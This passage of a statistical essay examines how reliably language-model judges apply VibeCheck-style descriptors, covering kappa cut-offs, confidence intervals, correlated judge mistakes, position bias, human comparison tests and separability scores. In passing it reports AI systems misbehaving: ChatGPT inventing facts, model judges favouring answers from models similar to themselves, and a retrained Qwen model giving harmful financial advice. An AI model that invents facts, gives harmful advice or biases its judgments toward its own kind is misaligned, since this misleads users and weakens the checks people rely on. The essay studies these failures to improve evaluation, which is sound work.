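| Chatbot Arena, writing and chat | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| HC3 (humans and GPT-3.5) | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
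| News summaries | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics problems | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Image captions | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 45 | 9 | 2 |

VibeCheck would have reported almost no descriptors under Krippendorff's standard. Raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 removes 36 of the 45 descriptors that pass at 0.4. The published lists include only descriptors that passed the actual cut-off of 0.2, so we cannot tell from them how many candidates it removed.

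### Why some descriptors score low

Use of personal pronouns has the lowest kappa on the main list, though it should be easy to judge, since a computer program could count the pronouns exactly. Dunlap and colleagues found that "I", "we" and "you" appeared three times as often in Llama's answers as in those of GPT-4 and Claude, but the judges agreed less on this trait than on humour.

One likely reason is that most answers contain some pronouns, so the judges have to estimate which contains more. The descriptor runs from "rarely or never" to "frequently" but doesn't specify whether a long answer with ten pronouns ranks above a short one with six. One judge may also call a small difference a tie while the other picks one answer.

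Two descriptors from the mathematics data fit this explanation. The judges' kappa was 0.90 for step-by-step detail, whose high end includes explicit labels such as "Step 1", but only 0.33 for the amount of mathematical notation. Spotting a label is easier than comparing two amounts. Even response length, which a program can also measure exactly, had a kappa of only 0.50 on HC3.

Kappa measures how well a descriptor works with particular judges, so a low value does not prove that the descriptor is vague. If the feature it describes can be counted, replacing the judges with a count is better than applying a stricter cut-off, which would discard the descriptor.

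Humility (0.41) probably does have a wording problem. Its low end is an answer that "projects confidence and completeness without discussing limitations", and its high end is one that often acknowledges limits or uncertainty. These aren't exact opposites, because an answer can sound confident throughout and still finish with a list of caveats. One judge might respond to the tone and the other to the caveats. VibeCheck warns GPT-4o against combining several concepts in one descriptor, but this descriptor combines two. Splitting it into "sounds confident" and "mentions limitations" would show which part causes the disagreement.

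Other disagreements arise because the judges have different information. Dunlap and colleagues describe a question about whether the *European Thyroid Journal* was entirely open access or also sold subscriptions. Llama answered that it offered both, while GPT-4 answered that it was open access. To rank the answers on technical accuracy, a judge needs the journal's policy at the time the user asked. Two judges trained on data from different periods may reasonably disagree, and clearer wording would not resolve this.

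### The margin of error

Kappa is an estimate from a sample, and another sample of prompts would give a somewhat different value. McHugh gives an approximate standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation:

SE = √(Po × (1 − Po) / n) / (1 − Pe)

Here n is the number of pairs that both judges assessed. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa.

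In the earlier 200-pair example, Po was 0.70 and Pe was 0.345, so the standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) / 0.655, or 0.049. The interval is therefore 0.54 ± 0.10, or about 0.44 to 0.64. The lower end is "moderate" and the upper end "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, but "weak" and "moderate" on McHugh's. The whole interval is below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667.

The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. With 800 pairs and the same proportions, the margin would be about 0.05. McHugh suggests at least 30 comparisons as a general minimum, but with 30 pairs the interval would run from 0.29 ("fair") to 0.79 ("substantial").

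The formula is an approximation that leaves out the uncertainty in chance agreement and can produce impossible values near the ends of the scale. For the 58 right eyes in the vets' data, Kowalska and colleagues calculated an interval of 0.66 to 1.17, although kappa cannot exceed 1. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Kowalska and colleagues warn that analysing both eyes of each dog as if they were independent makes intervals too narrow. The same would happen with descriptors if a dataset contained several pairs from one conversation. Repeatedly resampling whole conversations and recalculating kappa would give a more realistic interval.

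VibeCheck reports neither confidence intervals for its kappas nor the chance agreement needed to calculate them. If the three verdicts were about equally common, the margin of error for 839 test pairs would be roughly 0.05. The interval would then be 0.58 to 0.66 for humour (kappa 0.62) and 0.36 to 0.46 for humility (kappa 0.41). The first includes the 0.6 cut-off and the second includes 0.4, so it is unclear whether either descriptor's true kappa reaches its cut-off.

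### Fixed cut-offs and their alternatives

A fixed cut-off has practical advantages. If researchers publish it in advance, they cannot lower it later to keep a descriptor they like. Other teams can apply the same rule to their own descriptors. A program can also apply it without human raters, which matters for a system that tests up to ten new candidates in every round.

A low cut-off is reasonable for this sort of early filtering. A poor descriptor that gets through still has to pass VibeCheck's separability test, but a good one that misses the cut-off is lost unless a later round proposes it again.

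Using the same cut-off does not make kappas fully comparable. Kappa depends on prevalence, the judges' habits and how the researchers set up the judging. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that small choices, such as which model to use or how to word the prompt, could shift a language model's labels by 12 to 85 percentage points. A descriptor near the cut-off might therefore pass with one prompt and fail with another.

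Even a high kappa is informative only if the judges followed a sound procedure. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, requires them to follow the same written instructions without consulting each other, and warns that two judges may not be enough. Judges who settle doubtful cases together will agree more often, but their agreement no longer shows that other people could reproduce the results.

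The main alternative is to choose the cut-off according to what the descriptor is for. If a researcher wants to know which of two models jokes more on average, a modest kappa may be enough. Random mistakes on individual pairs will make the measured difference smaller, but over hundreds of pairs they are unlikely to reverse it. If a developer wants to use the same descriptor to flag individual answers, each mistake means that an answer is wrongly flagged or missed. A judge who is wrong on 28% of answers, as in the balanced example with a kappa of 0.2, would be of little use for this.

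The type of mistake matters as well as the number. Reidsma and Carletta showed this with a simulation in which they knew the correct labels. They created 3,000 examples with five possible labels, added errors to imitate human coders, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the examples and tested it on the other 1,000. When the errors were random, the network learned to ignore them, and its true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy even when kappa was low.

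The result was different when the simulated coders overused one label. The network learned this bias, and because the test labels had the same bias, its measured accuracy was too high. This happened only at kappas below about 0.55 when the real relationship between the features and the labels was very strong, but it could happen even above 0.8 when the relationship was weak. Reidsma and Carletta therefore recommend looking for patterns in the disagreements instead of relying on a single threshold.

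In the 200-pair example, the disagreements are balanced. Judge 1 chose A and judge 2 chose a tie on 15 pairs, and the reverse happened on another 15. If the split had been 28 to 2, one judge would clearly have been more willing to choose A. But this check cannot detect a bias that both judges share.

Another standard is how well people agree on the same task. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes a proposal by Wong and colleagues to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks based on replication, because fixed ones are too rigid for subjective tasks. For descriptors, this could mean asking several people to judge the same pairs. If people reach a kappa of only 0.45 on friendliness, it makes little sense to reject the descriptor because two models fall short of 0.667. But a kappa of 0.64 between models on the use of bold type suggests that they are poor judges of it if people reach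 0.90. The drawback is the cost of human raters. Dunlap and colleagues published kappas only for their two model judges, so this comparison is not possible for VibeCheck's descriptors.

Researchers can apply whatever cut-off they choose to the lower end of kappa's confidence interval instead of to kappa itself. James recommends reporting intervals in any case, and under this rule a smaller sample needs a higher kappa to pass. The rule would affect even VibeCheck's lenient cut-off of 0.2. On science and coding prompts, a descriptor about disclaimers and safety had a kappa of 0.26 from 347 test pairs. If the three verdicts were equally common, its interval would run from about 0.18 to 0.34, and the descriptor would fail until more data narrowed the interval.

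## When the judges are language models

The kappas that VibeCheck reports measure agreement between two language models. If both models pick the same answer as the funnier one, they may still both be wrong, and this is more likely if they tend to make the same mistakes.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose the right verdict on every pair is either A or B, and each is right for half of the pairs. Two judges are each right with probability q, whichever verdict is correct, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability q², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)²:

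Po = q² + (1 − q)²

Each judge picks A half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5. Putting both values into the formula for kappa gives:

kappa = (q² + (1 − q)² − 0.5) / 0.5 = 4q² − 4q + 1 = (2q − 1)²

Rearranging the equation gives q = (1 + √kappa) / 2, so a kappa of 0.2 implies an accuracy of 72% and a kappa of 0.6 implies 89%, as listed earlier. The average kappa on VibeCheck's main list is 0.51, which implies 86%.

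Because of the square, two judges who are right only 28% of the time also reach a kappa of 0.2. This could happen if both mistook the low end of a descriptor for the high end and vice versa.

If the judges' accuracies, q₁ and q₂, differ, kappa is (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1). Two judges with accuracies of 95% and 61% would also have a kappa of about 0.2. If one judge is always right, the formula becomes 2q − 1, which is the kappa between the other judge and the correct labels. A judge with 72% accuracy therefore has a kappa of 0.44 with the correct labels but only about 0.2 with an equally accurate judge. If mistakes were independent, the kappa between two models would understate how well each agrees with the correct labels.

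### When judges share mistakes

Language models learn from similar text, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. In an extreme case, both judges always pick the longer answer as the funnier one. If the longer answer is funnier in only half the pairs, each judge is right half the time, but they never disagree, so their kappa is 1.

For cases between these extremes, let r be the correlation between the judges' mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same pairs. The correlation adds r × q(1 − q) to the probability that both are right, and the same amount to the probability that both are wrong, so:

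kappa = (2q − 1)² + 4r × q(1 − q)

The table shows how accurate each judge must be to produce a given kappa:

| Correlation of mistakes | Kappa 0.51 | Kappa 0.64 | Kappa 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 87% | 93% |
| 0.39 | 72% | 82% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 76% | 89% |

Shared mistakes matter most when kappa is moderate, as it is for most of VibeCheck's descriptors. Two judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.39 would have a kappa of 0.39, almost twice VibeCheck's minimum, even if each were right only half the time.

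### How often models err together

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The correlation between two models' mistakes averaged 0.39.

Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent judges, using a formula from survey statistics for k judges:

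effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges whose mistakes have a correlation of r = 0.39 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.6. If the mistakes of VibeCheck's two judges were equally correlated, the pair would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

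Unanimous labels were also less reliable than they would have been with independent judges. The nine models gave the same label on 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Kohli calculates that the error rate for independent judges would have been about 0.02%.

Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. The correlation averaged 0.39 between models from different companies and about 0.44 between models from the same company. The most similar pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average to 0.46. The average was 0.44 when the models had to pick the better of two answers, which is closer to judging descriptors.

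Judges can be expected to share some mistakes because some items are hard for everyone. In Kohli's analysis, difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Some of the answers counted as mistakes may also have been reasonable readings that a minority of the 100 people shared.

Judges can also make the same mistakes because they lack the same knowledge. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models whether factual claims were true, including 300 with an altered number and another 300 with an altered name. All three models accepted the same false claim about 3 times as often as independent mistakes would predict when a number was altered, and 18 times as often when a name was altered. When the models also received a trusted reference text, all three never accepted the same false claim.

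Errors that judges share are hard to find by checking the pairs on which the judges disagree. They are also more likely with descriptors such as "is technically accurate", which take outside knowledge to assess, than with ones such as "contains a joke", which can be checked from the answer alone.

In an example from Dunlap and colleagues' VibeCheck paper, a user asked which way the parabola x = ay² opens if a is negative. GPT-4 correctly answered that it opens to the left, and Llama answered that it opens downwards. GPT-4o-mini, judging the two answers on technical accuracy, chose Llama's answer. The descriptor asks for the factually correct answer, so its wording did not cause the error. VibeCheck's other judge was Llama-3-70B, the model that had given the wrong answer. If it had repeated its mistake as a judge, the two judges would have agreed and the descriptor's kappa would have gone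 up.

A related problem is that judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. They measured the similarity of two models by how much the models agreed beyond what two independent models of the same accuracy would. For two equally accurate judges and two possible labels, this measure equals r in the formula above.

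All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and this remained true after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored lower than the Llama model, at 41% compared with 51%.

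The study shows that similarity correlates with higher marks, not that it causes them. Still, the correlation is a reason to be wary when a judge compares its own answers with another model's, as Llama-3-70B does in VibeCheck. The risk of bias is probably greater for descriptors that imply quality, such as accuracy or clarity, than for the use of bold type.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but Kohli's panel included models from 2025, and the panel's mistakes were still strongly correlated. Better judges make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to detect by comparing models.

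### Judges that repeat themselves

Running the same judge twice is easier than adding a second judge, but it is even worse at revealing bias, because a judge with a fixed bias will make the same mistakes both times.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models from nine providers, including models released as late as March 2026. The models made about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which includes verdicts from human experts, a judge picks the better of two answers. On JudgeBench, it picks the objectively correct one. RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

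Two of the judges were almost perfectly consistent, but their choices depended on which answer came first. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but was 19 percentage points away from the even split between positions expected of an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and was 12.5 points away.

Norman and colleagues also found a large gap between raw agreement and kappa when they compared the judges with people. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap was 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge.

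Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for this gap, cannot account for all of it. If the three verdicts were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. Under the same assumption, a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to about 65% agreement over all pairs, so ties probably account for roughly half of the gap. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was only about 10 points.

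Performance on one task was also a poor guide to performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. A judge that matches people's overall preferences may therefore still apply a particular descriptor poorly.

### Scoring order-dependent verdicts as ties

VibeCheck guards against position bias by recording a 0 whenever a judge's choice changes with the order of the answers. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore produce only zeros instead of false preferences.

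Recording a 0 when the verdict depends on the order of presentation can hide small differences. A judge may notice that one answer is slightly friendlier, but if the difference is so small that the order decides the verdict, the pair gets the same 0 as two equally friendly answers.

Norman and colleagues' results suggest how often this might happen. GPT-4o-mini, one of VibeCheck's judges, changed its verdict when the order changed on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 38.0% of JudgeBench pairs. For Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of VibeCheck's other judge, the figures were 7.7% and 25.3%. The best recent judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their verdicts on less than 4% of pairs on both benchmarks. These tests concerned quality and correctness, so the rates for descriptors could be quite different.

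VibeCheck recovers some of the lost verdicts by combining two judges. When one judge gives a 0 and the other gives a preference, the combined verdict follows the preference. That verdict then depends on a single judge, which may be the model that wrote one of the answers.

The tie rule can also raise kappa even when the judges have no shared idea of which answer has more of the trait. Suppose two judges compare 100 pairs. On 40 close pairs, both pick whichever answer comes first, so both get a 0. On the other 60, each judge consistently picks A on half and B on half, but their choices are unrelated, so they match on 30 pairs. Observed agreement is 0.70 and chance agreement is 0.34 (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), which gives a kappa of 0.55. That is higher than the average on VibeCheck's main list.

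Researchers can detect this by recalculating kappa on only the pairs where both judges picked A or B, which would give 0 in the example. They can also record order-dependent verdicts separately from cases where the judge itself returned a tie or marked the descriptor as not applicable.

Neither step shows whether a tie was correct. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* examines this using pairs that people had already compared. In one set of 100 pairs, both answers were correct but one had a gap in its supporting evidence, and two annotators both preferred the more complete answer on 91 pairs. In another set, one answer was only slightly more specific, and both annotators preferred it on only one pair. A tie is reasonable in the second set but loses information in the first.

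The judges in that study called more ties when told more strictly to ignore how answers displayed citations. Under some of these instructions, they called ties on pairs from the first set that clearly differed, though they still picked correct answers over wrong ones at least 93% of the time. The ties came from the wording of the prompt, not from swapping the order of the answers, so the study does not measure how many real differences VibeCheck's rule misses. But its method would work for descriptors. People could compare a sample of the pairs that received a 0 and count how many visibly differ.

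Swapping the order of the answers leaves other biases in place. A judge biased towards longer answers, or towards answers like its own, will usually show that bias in both orders.

### Statistics that describe the responses

Some reliability statistics need only one judge and no correct labels, which makes them attractive for automated evaluation. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, argues that these statistics can measure properties of the responses while appearing to measure the judge.

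KR-20 is a statistic for tests whose items are marked right or wrong. It is high when the items rank the test-takers consistently. In Zhu's experiment, short science answers took the place of test-takers, and the items were ten points that each answer might include. Zhu constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every point was known.

Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 180 answers, and 4.7% of its verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts on the same answers. KR-20 therefore did not measure the judge's reliability here, since a perfect judge would have received almost the same score.

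KR-20 depended mainly on how much the answers differed in quality. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.7%, it rose from 0.01 when the answers were of similar quality to 0.68 when their quality varied widely.

If Haiku's mistakes had been independent, its error rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. Its actual mistakes clustered in particular questions and answers, so KR-20 was 0.52. As with kappa, repeated mistakes made the measurements look more reliable.

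Zhu's argument concerns KR-20 and two related statistics. Unlike these, kappa compares two judges, but it also depends on the responses, since it falls when a trait is rare among them.

Zhu recommends reporting the judge's false positive and false negative rates, which requires correct labels for at least some of the data. Haiku credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and missed 0.1% of the points they contained. For a humour descriptor, the equivalent figures would be how often a judge reports nonexistent jokes and how often it misses real ones.

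### Do people apply the descriptor in the same way?

When researchers call a descriptor well defined, they could be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence for VibeCheck's descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Models apply the text alike | Agreement between models | A kappa for every descriptor |
| People apply the text alike | Agreement between people | None |
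| Models and people apply it as its words say | Comparison with facts that do not depend on the judges | A few examples |

An earlier study asked 200 people to describe how ChatGPT's answers differed from human ones, and Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's descriptors with the resulting list. The descriptors covered most of the differences but missed that ChatGPT may invent facts and that it keeps more strictly to the question. This shows that VibeCheck can find traits that people notice, but not that its judges pick the same answer as people when they apply a descriptor to a pair.

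Two studies from 2026 show how much agreement between model judges and people can vary. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B as the main judge to label how chatbots respond when a user challenges their answer. One expert labelled 320 of the responses, and a second independently labelled 100 of those.

| Label | Kappa, model and person | Kappa, two people |
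|---|---|---|
| Whether the chatbot kept its claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Whose authority it relied on | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| How it treated the user socially | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| What kind of support it gave | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Whether it apologised | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Across the first four labels, kappa was 0.67 between the model and the first expert and 0.58 between the two experts. The two figures come from samples of different sizes, so the model was not necessarily better than the second expert. Apologies were easy for both the experts and the model to label, probably because they usually contain recognisable words.

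The label for whether the chatbot kept its claim had four options: maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that these distinctions were difficult and that the model was not especially at fault, because the two kappas were nearly equal. But when the two experts agreed on this label, the model matched them only 44.9% of the time, which rose to 85.2% when the four options were merged into "kept" and "dropped". The model was therefore often wrong about the finer distinctions even when the experts found them clear, which the kappas alone did not show.

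The second study found much less agreement. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. Eight models took the role of the original poster and judged whether each reply would change the poster's mind. Half of the replies had done so. Kappa between each model and the posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18.

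Chen and colleagues report that the models agreed with one another much more than with the posters. By the earlier formulas, if the models' mistakes had been independent, the kappa between two models would have been roughly the product of their kappas with the correct labels, which is only a few hundredths. The models must have shared a way of judging the replies that the posters did not. For instance, they favoured replies that stayed close to the original post's vocabulary, while people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new.

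The labels here record whether one particular person changed their mind, and other people reading the same exchange might also have guessed badly. A low kappa therefore does not prove that the models are worse judges than people would be. To test that, a study would need several people to judge the same replies.

### The alternative annotator test

In 2025 Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. It requires at least three people to label the same sample. The test sets aside each person in turn and compares how well that person and the model agree with the remaining people on each item.

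Suppose three people and a model judge 100 pairs for humour, and we compare how well the model and the first person each match the other two people. The model matches them better on 12 pairs, the first person does on 18, and the two tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well as the first person on 82% of pairs, and the first person does at least as well as the model on 88%.

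Researchers allow the model to be slightly worse than a person because it is cheaper. They choose this allowance in advance and use a significance test to check whether the model's shortfall is smaller than the allowance. Here the shortfall is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.4. The model clearly passes the comparison with this person if the allowance is 20 points, but not if it is 10, because a true shortfall of 10 points or more would still be plausible. The model passes the whole test if it passes the comparison with at least half of the people.

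Like the replication benchmarks that Wong and colleagues proposed, the test uses human performance as its standard. Applying it to every descriptor takes a lot of human work. If three people judge 100 pairs for each of ten descriptors, they must give 3,000 verdicts.

The result also depends on how well the people agree. If their verdicts on a vague descriptor are close to random, a model can pass by matching them about as poorly as they match each other. The test should therefore accompany a measure of agreement between people.

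### Checking verdicts against the words

People can agree with each other and with the models without applying the descriptor as written. A program can check this for features such as pronouns or bold text by counting them in each answer and seeing whether the judge picked the one with more.

Humour has no such external standard. "Funny" largely means what most people find funny, so agreement between people is probably the best evidence available. Researchers can still check whether judges share a shortcut, such as rating an answer funnier when the only change is extra exclamation marks.

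Technical accuracy is different because all the judges can be wrong. The parabola most people remember from school is y = ax², which does open downwards when a is negative. People who had forgotten the difference might well agree with Llama, as GPT-4o-mini did. A panel of them could have a high kappa, and GPT-4o-mini could pass the alternative annotator test, but the verdict would still be wrong. Descriptors like this need judges who know the subject, or a reliable reference text like those Zhou and Lin gave their models.

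## Separability: how well a description tells two models apart

Judges can agree about a descriptor that does not distinguish the two models. Suppose Llama's answer is funnier in half of the pairs and GPT-4's is funnier in the other half. Two good judges will usually agree on which answer is funnier, so kappa will be high, but their judgments won't help anyone guess which model wrote which answer.

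VibeCheck measures separability with a score that averages the verdicts over all pairs. Each verdict is 1 if model A wins the pair, −1 if model B wins and 0 if they tie, so the score is the share of pairs A wins minus the share B wins. If A's answer is funnier in 90 of 200 pairs, B's is funnier in 50 and the other 60 are ties, the score is (90 − 50) / 200 = 0.20. A score of 1 or −1 means the same model wins every pair, and 0 means both models win equally often.

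### Origins of the score

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, used GPT-3 to generate descriptions of how two collections of text differ, such as "is military-related". GPT-3 read only five texts from each collection at a time, and its descriptions often failed to fit the rest, so a second model tested 60 candidates on 400 random pairs, each with one text from each collection. A description's "classification accuracy" was the share of pairs in which it correctly showed which text came from which collection.

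On 54 pairs of collections that people had already described, a version of GPT-3 with no extra training came close to a human description in 4 cases without this check and in 17 with it.

The second model judged each pair twice, in both orders. A pair counted as 1 if the model chose the right text both times, 0 if it chose the wrong one both times, and 0.5 if its choice depended on the order. VibeCheck's verdicts are the same three values on a different scale, so:

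separability score = 2 × classification accuracy − 1

A classification accuracy of 60% corresponds to a score of 0.20. The main difference is that VibeCheck compares two answers to the same prompt, not two random texts.

In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had three people rate each text separately, from 0 to 1, for how certain they were that a description was true of it. The description's "validity" was the average rating in one collection of texts minus the average in the other.

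For a trait that is either present or absent, the two methods give the same result. Pairs where both answers have the trait, or neither does, cancel out, leaving the difference between the two models' rates. If 14% of one model's answers contain a table and 1% of the other's do, both methods give 0.13.

Judging each answer separately and comparing answers side by side can give different results for traits that vary by degree. Most chatbot answers contain some personal pronouns, so "uses personal pronouns" is true of nearly every answer from either model, and its validity is close to 0. A judge who sees two answers side by side can still notice that one uses three times as many pronouns as the other.

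### Other meanings of "separability"

Other research on language models often uses "separability" for something unrelated to descriptors. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, use it for a measure of how distinct two models' answers to a prompt are. They sample five answers from each model and calculate the average similarity among each model's answers and between the two models' answers. Separability is the higher within-model average minus the between-model average. If the within-model averages are 0.8 and 0.7 and the between-model average is 0.5, separability is 0.3.

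Ghosh and colleagues wanted to find prompts on which people's preferences are stable. When raters compared five different pairs of summaries of the same news article, they consistently picked the same model only 46% of the time. A high value on this measure shows that the models write differently, but it does not show what the differences are.

*Back in Style* (2026) uses a similar calculation for simulated customers with different personalities. When GPT-4o-mini played an "anxious inquirer", its conversations had an average similarity of 0.618 to each other and 0.469 to other characters' conversations, which gives a separability of 0.149. Benchmark designers also use "separability" to mean how well a benchmark's scores distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

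### Frequency and directional accuracy

Kempf and colleagues point out that very different behaviour can produce a separability score of 0.10. They replace the score with two numbers. Frequency is the share of pairs on which the descriptor applies (the verdict is not 0). Directional accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the descriptor points to the model it is supposed to describe.

The descriptor points to the right model on frequency × accuracy of all pairs and to the wrong one on frequency × (1 − accuracy). Subtracting the second from the first gives:

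score = frequency × (2 × directional accuracy − 1)

For example, one descriptor might apply to 10% of pairs and always point to the right model. Another might apply to every pair but be right 55% of the time. In 1,000 pairs, the first has 100 wins and no losses, and the second has 550 wins and 450 losses. Both score 0.10. The first describes an uncommon behaviour that almost certainly identifies the model, while the second describes a slight tendency that nobody could detect from a few answers.

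Kempf and colleagues published both numbers for the differences they found, so the formula can be applied to real cases. They compared the original Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, with a version trained on risky financial advice, and the two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with each other.

| Description | Model | Frequency | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | retrained Qwen | 3.4% | 100% | 0.034 |
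| Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often oversimplified or overconfident | retrained Qwen | 17.2% | 96.5% | 0.160 |
| Gives much shorter answers | retrained Qwen | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.730 |
| Uses tables | newer Gemini | 11.4% | 96.5% | 0.106 |
| Uses headings and distinct sections | newer Gemini | 87.4% | 70.0% | 0.350 |

The first description is the most worrying and the most accurate, but it would fail VibeCheck's cut-off of 0.05 because it applied to only 17 of the 500 held-out prompts. The judge picked the retrained model all 17 times. If the two models had been equally likely to give harmful advice, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 130,000, so the difference is almost certainly real.

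The second description covers much of the same behaviour in broader words, and it passes easily. Whether a system reports the harmful advice can therefore depend on how the proposer words the description.

Frequency also depends on how the researchers run the judge. VibeCheck shows each pair in both orders and records a 0 if the judge's choice changes. Kempf and colleagues show each pair once, in a random order, and tell the judge to apply a series of tie-breakers before answering that a descriptor doesn't apply. Suppose a judge correctly picks model A on 40 of 100 pairs and picks whichever answer comes first on the other 60. VibeCheck's procedure gives a frequency of 40% and an accuracy of 100%. Showing each pair once, in a random order, gives a frequency of 100% and, on average, an accuracy of 70%. The score is 0.40 either way, so it is easier to compare between systems than frequency or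 accuracy.

### The margin of error

Even if two models do not differ, a score from a limited sample will rarely be exactly 0. Its standard error follows from the definition of variance, which is the average of the squared verdicts minus the square of the average verdict. The square of a verdict is 1 when the descriptor applies and 0 when it does not, so the average square is simply the frequency, f. With a score of s from n pairs:

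SE = √((f − s²) / n)

In the humour example with 90 wins, 50 losses and 60 ties, f is 0.70 and s is 0.20. The standard error is √((0.70 − 0.04) / 200) = 0.057, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.31.

The formula also shows that VibeCheck reduces the standard error by asking the judge about each pair twice, once in each order. In the example of the judge who often picked the first answer, the score was 0.40 whether the judge saw both orders or only one. With 100 pairs, however, the standard error is 0.049 with both orders and 0.092 with one. Reaching 0.049 with one order would take about 350 pairs, and so about 350 verdicts instead of 200.

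### Testing the 0.05 cut-off

VibeCheck keeps a descriptor if its score is at least 0.05 above or below zero. If a descriptor's true score is 0 and it applies to half of the pairs, the standard error on the 278 training pairs for writing and chat prompts is √(0.5 / 278) = 0.042. The cut-off is then 1.18 standard errors from zero, so about 24% of such descriptors will pass by chance. With the 839 pairs in the full Chatbot Arena training set, the standard error is 0.024 and about 4% will pass.

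The table gives the approximate chance that a descriptor with no true difference will pass on four of VibeCheck's training sets.

| Training data | Pairs | Frequency 20% | Frequency 50% | Frequency 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 218 | 10% | 30% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena, writing and chat | 278 | 6% | 24% | 35% |
| Chatbot Arena, science and coding | 346 | 4% | 19% | 30% |
| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | 839 | 0.1% | 4% | 11% |

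The same cut-off is strict for rare traits and lenient for common ones. On the smaller datasets, a descriptor that applies to most pairs, such as one about tone, has a good chance of passing even if it doesn't tell the two models apart. The number of such descriptors that pass grows with the number of candidates tested.

The cut-off can also reject real differences. If the true score is 0.10 and the frequency is 50%, a descriptor will miss the cut-off about 12% of the time with 278 pairs and 2% of the time with 839. If the true score is exactly 0.05, it will miss it about half the time, however large the sample.

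A descriptor should pass both a cut-off on the size of its score and a test of whether chance could explain that score. If a descriptor applies to half of the pairs, a dataset needs about 770 pairs in total for a score of 0.05 to be 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual standard for a single test. Among the seven VibeCheck datasets, only the full Chatbot Arena set is that large. Zhong and colleagues' 2023 system tested for chance by keeping a description only if its p-value was below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than once in a thousand tests.

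Another remedy is to use the held-out test pairs as a second filter. On the writing data, a descriptor with no true difference has a 24% chance of passing on the training pairs, but only about a 3% chance of passing on both the training pairs and the 277 test pairs in the same direction. VibeCheck already has verdicts for the test pairs, so no new ones would be needed. But the test pairs would no longer be fresh data for measuring the final list.

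### The 1% cut-off

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a much lower cut-off. They call a description valid if a judge finds it true of one model's answers more often than the other's by over 1 percentage point. To produce the descriptions, they feed other models' answers through one model and use a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity into thousands of features that people can interpret. A language model then describes the features that appear more often in one set of answers, and the judge checks each description against each answer.

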